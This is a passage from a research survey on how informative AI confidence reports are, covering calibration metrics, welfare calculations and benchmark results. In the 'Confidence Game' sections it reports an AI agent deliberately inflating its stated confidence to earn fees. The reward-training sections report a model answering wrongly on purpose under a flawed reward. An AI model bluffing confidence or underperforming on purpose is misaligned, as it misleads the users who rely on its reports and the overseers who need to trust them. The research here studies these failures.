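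Training can also improve calibration without making confidence reports more informative. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B with a reward for right answers and a penalty for the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The calibration error fell, but the AUROC did not rise. The model kept stating a few high values and only changed how often it used each one, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones.

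### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study systems that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. For each share of questions answered, they compare the system's accuracy with that of an ideal version, which answers every question it would get right before any it would get wrong. If a system is right on 70% of all questions, the ideal version is 100% accurate when it answers up to 70% of them. If the ideal version answers 80%, its accuracy is 70/80, or 87.5%.

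They show that the gap between a real system and this ideal is at most the sum of five parts:

- Inherent noise: the input doesn't fully determine the right answer.
- Limits of the model: its answers are worse than the best possible ones for the same inputs.
- Ranking error: the answers with the highest confidence are not those with the highest true chance of being right.
- Sampling noise: a finite test set gives an imprecise threshold and an imprecise accuracy.
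- Practical shortcomings: training is imperfect, or the tasks differ from those in training.

Rescaling confidence scores without changing their order does not change which half, or which tenth, of the answers has the highest confidence. Accuracy therefore stays the same at every share of questions answered, and so does the gap. Recalibration does help users who take the scores at face value choose the right share of answers to accept, which this comparison leaves out. But it doesn't give them a better set of answers at that share.

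The most common calibration method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores behind the probabilities by a constant. This never changes how inputs rank by confidence when there are two possible answers, but it sometimes does when there are three or more, because the scaled confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options. In one of Rabanser and Papernot's examples, two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 before scaling and 0.411 and 0.428 afterwards. Such swaps are rare because they require closely matched scores.

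Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of images in 100 categories, fit this analysis. Temperature scaling consistently improved the calibration of three kinds of image classifier but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging can change the order substantially. Some recalibration methods can even widen the gap by giving one value to a range of scores, which discards the order within that range.

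Rabanser and Papernot also suggest a test for missing information. A second model predicts the first model's mistakes from the first model's internal features. If it predicts them better than the first model's confidence does, that confidence leaves out available information. On CIFAR-100, the second model added much information both before and after temperature scaling.

Their ideal requires more than knowing V. They describe it as ranking answers by their true chance of being right, but the formula for its accuracy assumes that every such chance is either 0 or 1. In the example with easy and hard questions, a user who sees V and accepts only the easy half is right 90% of the time, which is 10 points below the ideal even though the report has no noise. The ranking error is zero here because it compares the accepted answers with those that have the highest true chance of being right, and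 these are the same answers. Of the five parts, the ranking error corresponds most closely to the loss from a noisy report.

### A study of 87 open conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) shows how useful a badly calibrated report can be. The researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, and state that chance for each. The model then spent about three weeks working on them. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures, mostly because someone had already resolved them or because the statement was faulty. Of the remaining 87, the model resolved nine, with proofs that the proof checker Lean could verify.

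| Stated chance | Conjectures | Mean stated chance | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90 or more | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model's mean stated chance of resolving a conjecture was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but its actual success rate was 0.103. Khaitan and colleagues observe that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a full proof. Even so, the AUROC was 0.714, so a resolved conjecture usually received a higher rating than an unresolved one.

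The Brier score was 0.351. Calculated from the five bands, it is the base uncertainty (0.093) minus the resolution (0.010) plus the calibration error (0.267). A constant forecast of 0.103 would have scored 0.093 with no calibration error, but it would not have helped anyone choose between conjectures.

Suppose each attempt uses resources worth 15% of the value of a success. An attempt is then worth making if its chance of success is above 15%, or equivalently if its probability of failure is below the tolerance q = 0.85. The table gives the net result of several policies, in units of the value of one success.

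| Policy | Attempts | Successes | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try all | 87 | 9 | −4.05 |
| Try none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try those rated 0.70 or more | 26 | 6 | +2.10 |
| Try those rated 0.75 or more | 17 | 4 | +1.45 |
| Try those rated 0.80 or more | 9 | 3 | +1.65 |
| Know the outcomes in advance | 9 | 9 | +7.65 |

A user who takes the stated chances at face value tries all 87 conjectures, because every stated chance is far above 15%, and loses 4.05. A user given the calibrated constant of 0.103 tries none, because it is below 15%, and gets 0. A user who ignores the size of the numbers and tries only the 17 conjectures rated 0.75 or more gains 1.45. This is still far below the 7.65 that a user who knew every outcome would gain, but noise in the report may explain only part of the difference, because knowing the outcomes gives more information than knowing V. With only one recorded outcome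 per conjecture, it isn't possible to tell from the data how much a perfect report of V would have earned.

The gain of 1.45 is also uncertain, because the cutoff of 0.75 was chosen after the results were in and there were only nine successes. With two fewer successes among the 17, the net result would have been −0.55. Khaitan and colleagues give a 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5% for the overall success rate, which includes the break-even rate of 15%, so the advice not to try all of them is also uncertain.

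Five of the nine successes came from two families of closely related problems, which further weakens the evidence. Eight of the nine were among the lesser-known conjectures, so the data provide almost no evidence of how well the ratings order the better-known ones. Khaitan and colleagues add that the model may have put more effort into some conjectures than others, which could have contributed to the ranking.

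## Reports whose mistakes depend on the error or on incentives

In the noisy report that Gans sketches, the noise is independent of the true error. The welfare formula for the normal case also depends on this independence, but real reports may lack it. An AI system can understate its error most on the tasks it handles worst, and it can overstate its confidence because training or instructions reward overconfidence. The noise level τ then no longer indicates how much a report is worth.

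### Mistakes that depend on the error

A constant bias is harmless once users know about it. Suppose every report on the two-span bridge is too low by 1. The reports are then −2/3 for short spans and 1/3 for long spans. Both are below the tolerance of 1, so a user who takes them at face value relies on the AI for both kinds of span and loses 0.133 per task. A user who adds the 1 back earns the full 0.133.

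Users can't undo mistakes that affect only some tasks, because they don't know which reports to correct. The loss in welfare also depends on which spans are mislabeled. Suppose an indicator marks each span as safe or dangerous, and the user relies on the AI whenever it shows "safe". If it wrongly marks 10% of long spans as safe, the user relies on the AI for an extra 8% of all tasks, losing 1/3 on each, and welfare falls from 0.133 to 0.107. If it wrongly marks 10% of short spans as dangerous, the user misses a gain of 2/3 on 2% of all tasks, and welfare falls only to 0.120. The first error lowers welfare more because long spans are four times as common, even though each missed short span loses twice as much as a wrongly accepted long one.

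The same comparison shows when a "safe" report is worth acting on at all. Let good tasks have a local error of V₁, below the tolerance, and bad tasks a local error of V₂, above it. Relying on the AI gains 1 − V₁/q on a good task and loses V₂/q − 1 on a bad one. The user should therefore act on "safe" only if

(good tasks marked safe) / (bad tasks marked safe) > (V₂ − q)/(q − V₁).

In the bridge example, the right-hand side is 1/2. Since long spans are four times as common as short ones, the indicator has to mark a long span as safe less than half as often as a short one. Even if it marks every short span as safe, it becomes worthless once it also marks half of the long ones as safe.

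Reports on a continuous scale have the same problem. Suppose a report reflects only a fraction k of the differences between tasks:

S = μ + k(V − μ) + independent noise.

Gans's report has k = 1. If k is below 1, the report understates large errors and overstates small ones. A user who knows k can correct this by rescaling the report, but rescaling also magnifies the independent noise. The signal share becomes k²ω² divided by the sum of k²ω² and the variance of the independent noise. The table compares three reports with the same noise level (τ = 1.35) for the paint buyer with a tolerance of 4. This buyer would gain €0.62 per room from seeing the true error.

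| Report | k | Independent noise | Correlation with true error | Gain at best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates differences between tasks | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 | €0.56 |
| Noise unrelated to the error | 1 | 1.35 | 0.74 | €0.23 |
| Flattens differences between tasks | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.45 | €0.01 |

Flattening does harm when it shrinks the real differences but leaves the random noise as large as before. It is not a flaw in itself, since calibration also pulls reports towards the average.

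Wang and colleagues found signs of flattening in Qwen3-8B, even after training that rewarded honest confidence. The model's success rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, an easier test, but its mean stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. Its overconfidence was therefore greater on the harder test. These averages don't show how well the model's confidence separates right from wrong answers within each test.

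### The Confidence Game

Mistakes can also depend on what the reporter stands to gain. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that earns a fee whenever the user relies on it, whether or not the agent succeeds. The numbers below come from the paper's experiments.

A completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.5, or pay the agent 0.1 and risk a failure. Delegating is better if the chance of failure is below q = 0.4. The agent fails on 15% of easy tasks and 85% of hard ones. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one 20%. Separately, an agent is either honest or strategic. The user can't see the agent's ability or honesty, but she starts with a belief about each.

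Each of the two rounds has the same steps:

1. The agent learns whether the task is easy or hard for it.
2. It reports high or low confidence. An honest agent tells the truth, and a strategic one sends the report that maximises its fees.
3. The user delegates the task or does it herself, whichever pays more in that round.
4. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeds. Otherwise she learns nothing about its performance.
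5. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The strategic agent gives the first fee a weight of δ and the second a weight of 1 − δ.

#### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

In the second round the agent has no later fee to protect, so if the user delegates only after a high report, a strategic agent reports high confidence on every task. The user should still act on high reports if enough of them come from easy tasks. By the condition for a "safe" report, the ratio of easy tasks to bluffs on hard ones must exceed (0.85 − 0.4)/(0.4 − 0.15) = 1.8. If half of all tasks are easy, she should act on a high report only if she thinks the agent is at least 44% likely to be honest.

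Even though the agent's reputation is at stake in the first round, honesty is not an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour). If the user expected honest reports, she would take every high report as a sign of an easy task and every failure as bad luck. Failures would then not damage the agent's reputation for honesty, so a strategic agent could bluff on hard tasks without risk. Honest reporting can be an equilibrium only where the report doesn't affect the agent's payoff, for example because the user has stopped listening.

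#### When reputation restrains inflation

A bluff on a hard task earns the first fee, with weight δ, and leads to a failure with a probability of 0.85. If a failure ends the user's trust, the agent can expect to lose 0.85(1 − δ) of a fee in the second round. The bluff pays if δ is greater than 0.85(1 − δ), which means above 0.46. For a user who delegates only after high reports, Arghal and colleagues find three patterns:

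- If her trust would survive a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the future.
- If her trust would survive a success but not a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task when δ is above 0.46 and on some of them when it is below.
- If her trust would not survive even a successful high report, the agent bluffs on every hard task when δ is above 0.5 and on some of them when it is below.

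Reputation therefore reduces bluffing only where trust is fragile and the agent cares enough about the future. Even then the agent doesn't stop bluffing, because if it did, the user would again attribute failures to bad luck. In the simplest case, it bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves the user undecided about trusting it again. Making the agent value the future more changes how often the user forgives a failure, but not how often the agent bluffs.

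A strategic agent may also report low confidence on an easy task. This helps the agent only if the user treats a low report as a better sign than a high one, which she will do only if she thinks honesty is less than 50% likely.

### How a language model played the game

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the agent. The prompt stated the model's true chance of success, 85% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones, so a false report could not come from misjudging its own ability. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and values of δ, the model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. If every agent reported like this, a user should act on high confidence only when more than about 51% of tasks are easy.

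The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. At the highest value of δ, the equilibrium is to bluff on every hard task wherever the user trusts the agent at all, but the model bluffed on 72% of these tasks. The model also had to estimate its payoff from each report. In cases where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, these estimates implied a 68% chance of delegation on average. When one report had a higher estimated payoff, the model chose it 95% of the time. It therefore seems to have held back because its estimates were pessimistic, not because it preferred honesty.

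In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and gave its confidence, between 0 and 1, that its answer was correct. It did this once with a plain prompt and once in the first round of the game. The table covers 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Plain prompt | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of right answers | 0.726 | 0.665 |
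| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Mean confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but higher stated confidence explains only about a third of the increase. The rest comes from a fall in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain. The fall persisted when they shortened the prompt, lifted the limit on answer length or removed the instruction to reason. The loss of separation in confidence between right and wrong answers matters more to users, and it holds whatever caused the fall in accuracy. In the game, 56% of all reports were exactly 1.0, so users can't tell those answers apart by their stated confidence.

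### What the inflated reports cost

Bluffing harms even a user who knows about it. The next table gives the user's payoff per task in a single round where every agent is strategic, calculated from the model's reporting rates in the first experiment. Without any AI, the payoff is 0.5.

| Share of easy tasks | Honest reports | Inflated reports at face value | Inflated reports at best use |
|---|---|---|---|
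| 80% | 0.700 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| 20% | 0.550 | 0.348 | 0.500 |

When 80% of tasks are easy, reports of high confidence are still worth acting on, so even a well-informed user has to accept the bluffs along with the good outputs. When 20% are easy, a well-informed user stops delegating, which avoids the losses but also gives up the value an honest agent would have added.

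Arghal and colleagues extend this accounting to both rounds and to a mixture of honest and strategic agents. On average, a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knows how strategic agents report still incurs 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. About 48% of the gains are therefore unrecoverable, but better use of the reports could recover the other 20% that the first user loses.

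The unrecoverable part of the loss grows with the user's trust, from 59% when she thinks honesty is 10% likely to 95% when she thinks it is 90% likely. The loss is smaller when more agents are able, but it doesn't disappear. If all agents are strategic, a user who takes reports at face value loses 562% of the potential gains when no agents are able and 36% when all are. She is better off without the AI unless at least 64% are able.

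These figures depend on several choices. The experiments measured only first-round reports. About two thirds of the face-value user's loss occurs in the second round, where the accounting assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task. A formula that applies Bayes' rule stands in for the user, and real people may react differently to a failure. The results come from one model, which bluffed on 86% of hard tasks when given a different version of the prompt. Above all, the prompt called the model strategic, explained how it would earn its fee and told it to maximise its payoff. The experiments show that a model can follow such an incentive at the user's expense, but not that systems in ordinary use have one.

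### Rewarding accuracy and approval together

In the Confidence Game, the only penalty for a false report is a loss of reputation. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) consider an agent that is also scored for accuracy. With the Brier score, an agent whose true chance of success is p expects to lose (c − p)² by reporting c instead. It accepts this loss if the report gets it approval to act and the approval is worth more to it than the loss.

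Suppose approval is worth 0.09 on the scale of the score, and the user wants to approve every agent with a chance of at least 40%. If she approves all reports of 40% or more, agents with chances between 10% and 40% will exaggerate to qualify, since the expected penalty for exaggerating by 30 percentage points is 0.3² = 0.09. If she sets the bar at 70% instead, an agent with a chance of exactly 40% is just willing to exaggerate enough to qualify, and agents with lower chances are not, so she approves exactly the agents she wants.

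This works only if she knows how much the agent values approval, and only if that value is less than the penalty for exaggerating from 40% to 100%, which is 0.36 here. The reports also lose information, because every agent with a chance between 40% and 70% reports 70%. A second user who needs at least 60% can't tell which of these agents qualify.

If the probability of approval instead rises in a straight line with the report, agents exaggerate by the same amount wherever the scale leaves room to do so. Publishing that amount restores calibration, as with the constant bias on the bridge. But this rule can't approve every agent above 40% and reject every agent below, so a user who wants to screen agents well has to give them a reason to distort their reports by different amounts.

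### Whether ordinary training rewards overstated confidence

Much of the training of reasoning models is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and the kinds of answer that earn a reward become more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Stated confidence doesn't affect it, so the model neither gains nor loses by exaggerating. But a guess always has a chance of earning more than an admission of ignorance. Common tests also favor guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews influential evaluations and finds only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

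Models nevertheless become more confident under this reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and saw its mean confidence on competition problems rise from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Over five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, but the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance. They argue that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single right answer, so the model learns to put all its probability on one answer even when that answer is wrong.

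Other training methods affect confidence differently. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares several ways of training a smaller Qwen model on the same data. Training it to reproduce correct answers gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made calibration worse. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning produced accuracy about 3% higher than learning from correct answers, but most confidence values stayed close to 1.

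In these cases, overconfidence is a by-product, since the reward doesn't depend on it. Training on human ratings is closer to the Confidence Game because it rewards a model for sounding sure. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people tend to rate confident-sounding answers more highly, whether or not the answers are correct.

### Training that rewards honest confidence

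A reward can also make honesty the best policy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced one that subtracts the Brier score from the reward for a right answer:

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also gains by answering as well as it can.

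If the penalty counts double, an honest model's expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so on hard questions the model earns more by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed this in a small Qwen model that answered questions about supplied texts, some of which lacked the passages it needed. The table gives the share of correct answers.

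| Weight of the Brier penalty | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward for right answers only) | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With a weight of 2, accuracy fell by more than half on hard questions and by much less on easy ones. It fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another, so a flawed reward doesn't always cause a large drop. Among the rewards that gave models no reason to fail on purpose, the one based only on correct answers generally left them the most overconfident.

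Even the sound version can be hard to train with. Ma and colleagues found that a penalty with a weight of 1 reduced accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 40.0% to 32.8%. The reward still favours right answers, so they attribute the drop to a conflict during training: when a model is overconfident, changes that improve its accuracy tend to worsen its calibration. They therefore gave the answer and the stated confidence separate rewards, each affecting only its own part of the output. With this change, accuracy on the competition was 41.6% and the AUROC was 0.914, compared with an AUROC of 0.556 after ordinary training.

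Another obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already does. Wang and colleagues calculate that the push towards a particular confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model states it. Before training, the models they examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their answers, so training had few low-confidence reports to reward. This would explain why, in their experiments, the Brier penalty improved calibration without making the reports more informative. Ma and colleagues found that AUROC rose from 0.609 to 0.753 over their five tests under the same reward, so this obstacle doesn't always prevent improvement.

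Wang and colleagues address it by adding a training stage before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and they label each answer with the average of the share of attempts that were right and a score for that answer, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then train the model on equal numbers of answers at every confidence level, but let it learn the reasoning only from the right ones. Adding this stage improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers over 16 tests for all five reward methods they tried, with similar accuracy.

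## How informative the confidence reports of current AI systems are

In tests published in 2026, a right answer from a leading AI system typically had higher stated confidence than a wrong one in 60 to 85% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Reports of this quality can help some users, but they are far from showing the true error. Their quality depends on the task and on how the system produces them.

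### Where the reports come from

Most confidence reports come from one of four sources:

- Stated confidence: the model writes a number next to its answer. This works with any system.
- Token probabilities: a language model writes in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. A high average probability over the tokens of the answer counts as high confidence.
- Agreement: the user asks the same question several times and counts how many answers match.
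- Internal readings: researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal numerical states whether its answer is right. This requires access to those states and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared three of these sources on a small open model from Google. The test covered 10,705 answers, 81% of which were right. Nearly all the questions were about a passage that contained the answer.

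| Source | AUROC | Resolution | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reading | 0.88 | 0.064 | 0.22 |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.051 | 0.11 |
| Stated confidence | near 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.07 |

The most informative source of confidence scores had the worst calibration, and the best calibrated source carried almost no information. The model stated only eight different confidence values, so no cutoff separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Accepting every answer scored above 0.5 gave 82% accuracy with stated confidence and 95% with the internal reading. With the internal reading, this cutoff still accepted 76% of the correct answers. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged token probabilities over everything the model wrote, instead of using only those from the answer, the AUROC fell to 0.64.

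Stated confidence can be more informative in larger models. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked open models to predict news events from a set of articles. For GLM-4.5-Air, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 and a probe reached 0.78. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting, both reached about 0.76, but the probe was better calibrated. When this model gave its forecasts a 93% chance of being right, they were right 70% of the time.

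The probe's advantage was clearer in competition mathematics, where its AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.89, compared with 0.75 for token probabilities. After training with Ma and colleagues' separate rewards for answers and confidence, the AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.87.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement among a model's answers worked less well as a confidence measure than stated confidence or token probabilities. It scored models from 0 to 100 by how well a measure ranked useful answers above costly mistakes. Compared with the score models got from answering or refusing alone, stated confidence added 2.9 to 6.5 points and token probabilities added 1.1 to 6.8. Agreement among five answers lowered the score in three of four tests and added 0.2 points in the other, but these tests used only two small models.

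### Why the noise is hard to measure

Nobody observes the local error V. A test shows only whether each answer was right, which depends partly on chance. Even a perfect report of V therefore has an AUROC below 1 unless every answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

The highest possible AUROC depends on how much V varies. Take two tasks with error probabilities v and w, where v is lower. A perfect report ranks them correctly if the first answer is right and the second wrong, which has probability (1 − v)w. It ranks them wrongly in the opposite case, which has probability v(1 − w). The difference between these probabilities is w − v. Averaging over all pairs of tasks gives

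highest AUROC = 1/2 + D/(4μ(1 − μ)),

where μ is the mean error rate and D is the average difference in V between two random tasks.

If error probabilities are spread evenly between 10% and 30%, a perfect report has an AUROC of only 0.60. Spreading them evenly between 0% and 40% keeps the mean the same but raises the perfect report's AUROC to 0.71. An AUROC of 0.60 can come from a report with no noise on tasks with fairly similar error probabilities, or from a noisy report on tasks whose error probabilities vary more.

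The same formula holds for a noisy report after recalibration if D is the average difference between the error rates that two random reports indicate. AUROC therefore measures how far the reports separate tasks, and welfare with the existing report depends on this separation. AUROC does not measure how much better a perfect report would be, because that depends on the unknown spread of V.

#### What repetition leaves out

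Repeating a question shows how much a system's answers vary at random, but a system can also make the same mistake every time. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI agents decades of satellite data to analyse and asked them about changes in land use. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 226 of these questions three times each. It was right every time on 193, right once or twice on 13 and never right on 20. Those 20 questions account for about four fifths of its wrong answers.

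The amount of agreement among a model's answers also depends on how randomly it chooses its words, and this randomness need not affect accuracy. When Sarfati and colleagues increased it in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the share of answers that matched the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%.

Asking several systems helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models from six companies on the same questions and found an average correlation of 0.43 between their patterns of right and wrong answers. A provisional regrading reduced the correlation to 0.21.

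#### Missing and mistaken outcomes

Records from ordinary use are another poor guide to how noisy confidence reports are, because people often learn the outcome only for outputs they used. A user who accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence may never discover that most answers at 80% were good enough. They also can't tell from the record whether the cutoff has saved them from many mistakes or hardly any.

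The grading can also be wrong. Sánchez found that his automatic grader had rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as a date in another format. Models had stated at least 80% confidence on 72% of the answers originally graded wrong, compared with about 50% of those graded wrong after a provisional regrading.

### Estimating welfare from outcomes

A user who wants to know what a report is worth doesn't need to estimate its noise. It is enough to record reports and outcomes on a suitable sample and calculate the payoffs:

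1. Draw a random sample of tasks, including ones whose outputs the user would normally decline, and check every output.
2. Split the sample into two halves, keeping closely related tasks together.
3. In the first half, calculate the share of right outputs at each level of the report.
4. Set the cutoff that gives the highest average payoff in the first half. A right output earns 1, a wrong one earns 1 − 1/q, and a declined one earns 0.
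5. Apply this cutoff to the second half and average the payoffs.
6. From this average, subtract the payoff of the best blind choice, which the user also has to choose in the first half and test in the second.

A cutoff chosen and tested on the same outputs will look better than it is, which is why one half of the outputs is used to choose it and the other half to test it. Repeating this with many random splits shows how much the result depends on luck. The sample also has to be large if the tolerated error rate is low. With 10 errors among 100 accepted outputs, a 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 6% to 17%.

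### An audit of six leading models

Sánchez's audit provides enough detail for a rough version of this calculation. The models answered 41 questions about a folder of fictional financial documents, three times each, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The folder held only the documents they needed in one condition and also included many irrelevant ones in the other.

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. When given the full folder, it stated at least 90% confidence in 118 answers, with an average of 98%, and 81% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its stated confidence more. With the full folder, it was right on 89% of the answers in which it stated at least 90% confidence, and on 65% of those in which it stated between 80% and 89%.

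The table shows how useful these reports would have been to a user who accepts at most a 20% chance of error (a tolerance of 0.2). The user can accept every answer, none, or only those with a stated confidence of at least 90%. The figures come from the full-folder results in four confidence bands and exclude a few answers without a usable number.

| Model | Right overall | Right at 90% or more | AUROC from bands | Best blind choice | Payoff with report |
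|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 74% | 93.4% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.41 |
| GLM-5.3 | 81% | 91.8% | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Fable 5 | 81% | 88.9% | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 79.6% | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 74% | 78.2% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79% | 81.4% | 0.57 | 0 | 0.07 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were right about equally often, but the reports from Fable 5 would have added roughly four times as much value. By this calculation, the reports from Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 separated right from wrong answers better than those from Fable 5, which Sánchez calls the best separated of the six. Qwen3.8-Max was too unreliable for this user to adopt its answers blindly, but with its reports it was worth as much as any other model.

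The cutoff matters too. A user who took Fable 5's numbers at face value would accept every output with a reported confidence of 80% or higher and earn 0.14 instead of 0.31.

These payoffs are approximate. The interval around each model's accuracy extends about 7 or 8 points in either direction, the policy was chosen and tested on the same answers, and correcting the grades would change some of the figures. Sánchez therefore declines to rank the models.

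In the normal case, there is also a direct link between AUROC and welfare. A user whose tolerance equals the mean error gains

√2 × (1 − μ) × (AUROC − 1/2).

The error rates of Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 were both close to 20%, so this user is nearly indifferent about adopting either. The formula predicts gains of 0.22 and 0.30, and the gains in the table are 0.28 and 0.35. The formula can't be used for someone with a clear default, who gains less at the same AUROC.

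### Results on other tasks

The satellite study by Zhang and colleagues includes some of the newest models. The agents stated their confidence after analysing the data with their own code. The table shows the share of single attempts that were correct and the AUROC of the stated confidence.

| Model | Right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88.6% | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.9% | 0.84 |
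| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83.9% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 0.67 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 78.2% | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 0.70 |

The most accurate models did not have the most informative confidence reports. GPT-6.1 Terra's accuracy was about ten percentage points lower than GPT-6 Sol's, but its confidence better separated its own right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROCs measure only this separation within each model, so they don't show which model a user should choose.

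Decision models choose among given options in a single step, and their main output is a probability for each option. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.90 for six such models on 1,273 questions. GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave a probability of at least 90% to 979 of its answers, and 2.7% of those were wrong. Solar Decide gave at least 90% to 1,017 answers, and 10.8% of those were wrong. A user who can accept a 5% risk of error could rely on answers in this range from GPT-6 Luna Decisions but not from Solar Decide.

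#### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 families, most of which have newer successors. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that the model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

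Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%.

The Brier score combines accuracy with informativeness, so similar scores can come from confidence reports that differ greatly in informativeness. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of questions. A constant report of 82.7% would have scored 0.143, so the model's varying confidence improved its score by 0.040. The volunteer was right on 70.5% of questions. A constant report of 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's varying confidence improved the score by 0.103. The volunteer knew less than the model but was much better at telling which answers to trust. However, this is only one person, and the mix of easy and unanswerable questions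 made some of the differences obvious.

### Reports during a long task

A user may want to know early in a long task whether to let an agent continue. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and compared the models' stated confidence at several points with the final outcome. Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number.

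They also found overconfidence late in the runs that did not show up in the average over all points. Long runs are often going badly, and early reports from shorter or easier runs can hide the late overconfidence in the average. A user deciding at step 40 needs to know how reliable reports are at that stage.

Accurate confidence reports on single steps aren't enough to tell how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose that each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and that all must be right for the task to succeed. The task succeeds about 60% of the time if errors are independent and 95% of the time if they always occur together. A report of 95% for each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases. In the runs that Lin and colleagues recorded, errors at different steps were correlated, so multiplying the confidence in each step would give the wrong probability of success.

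### Tests of deferral

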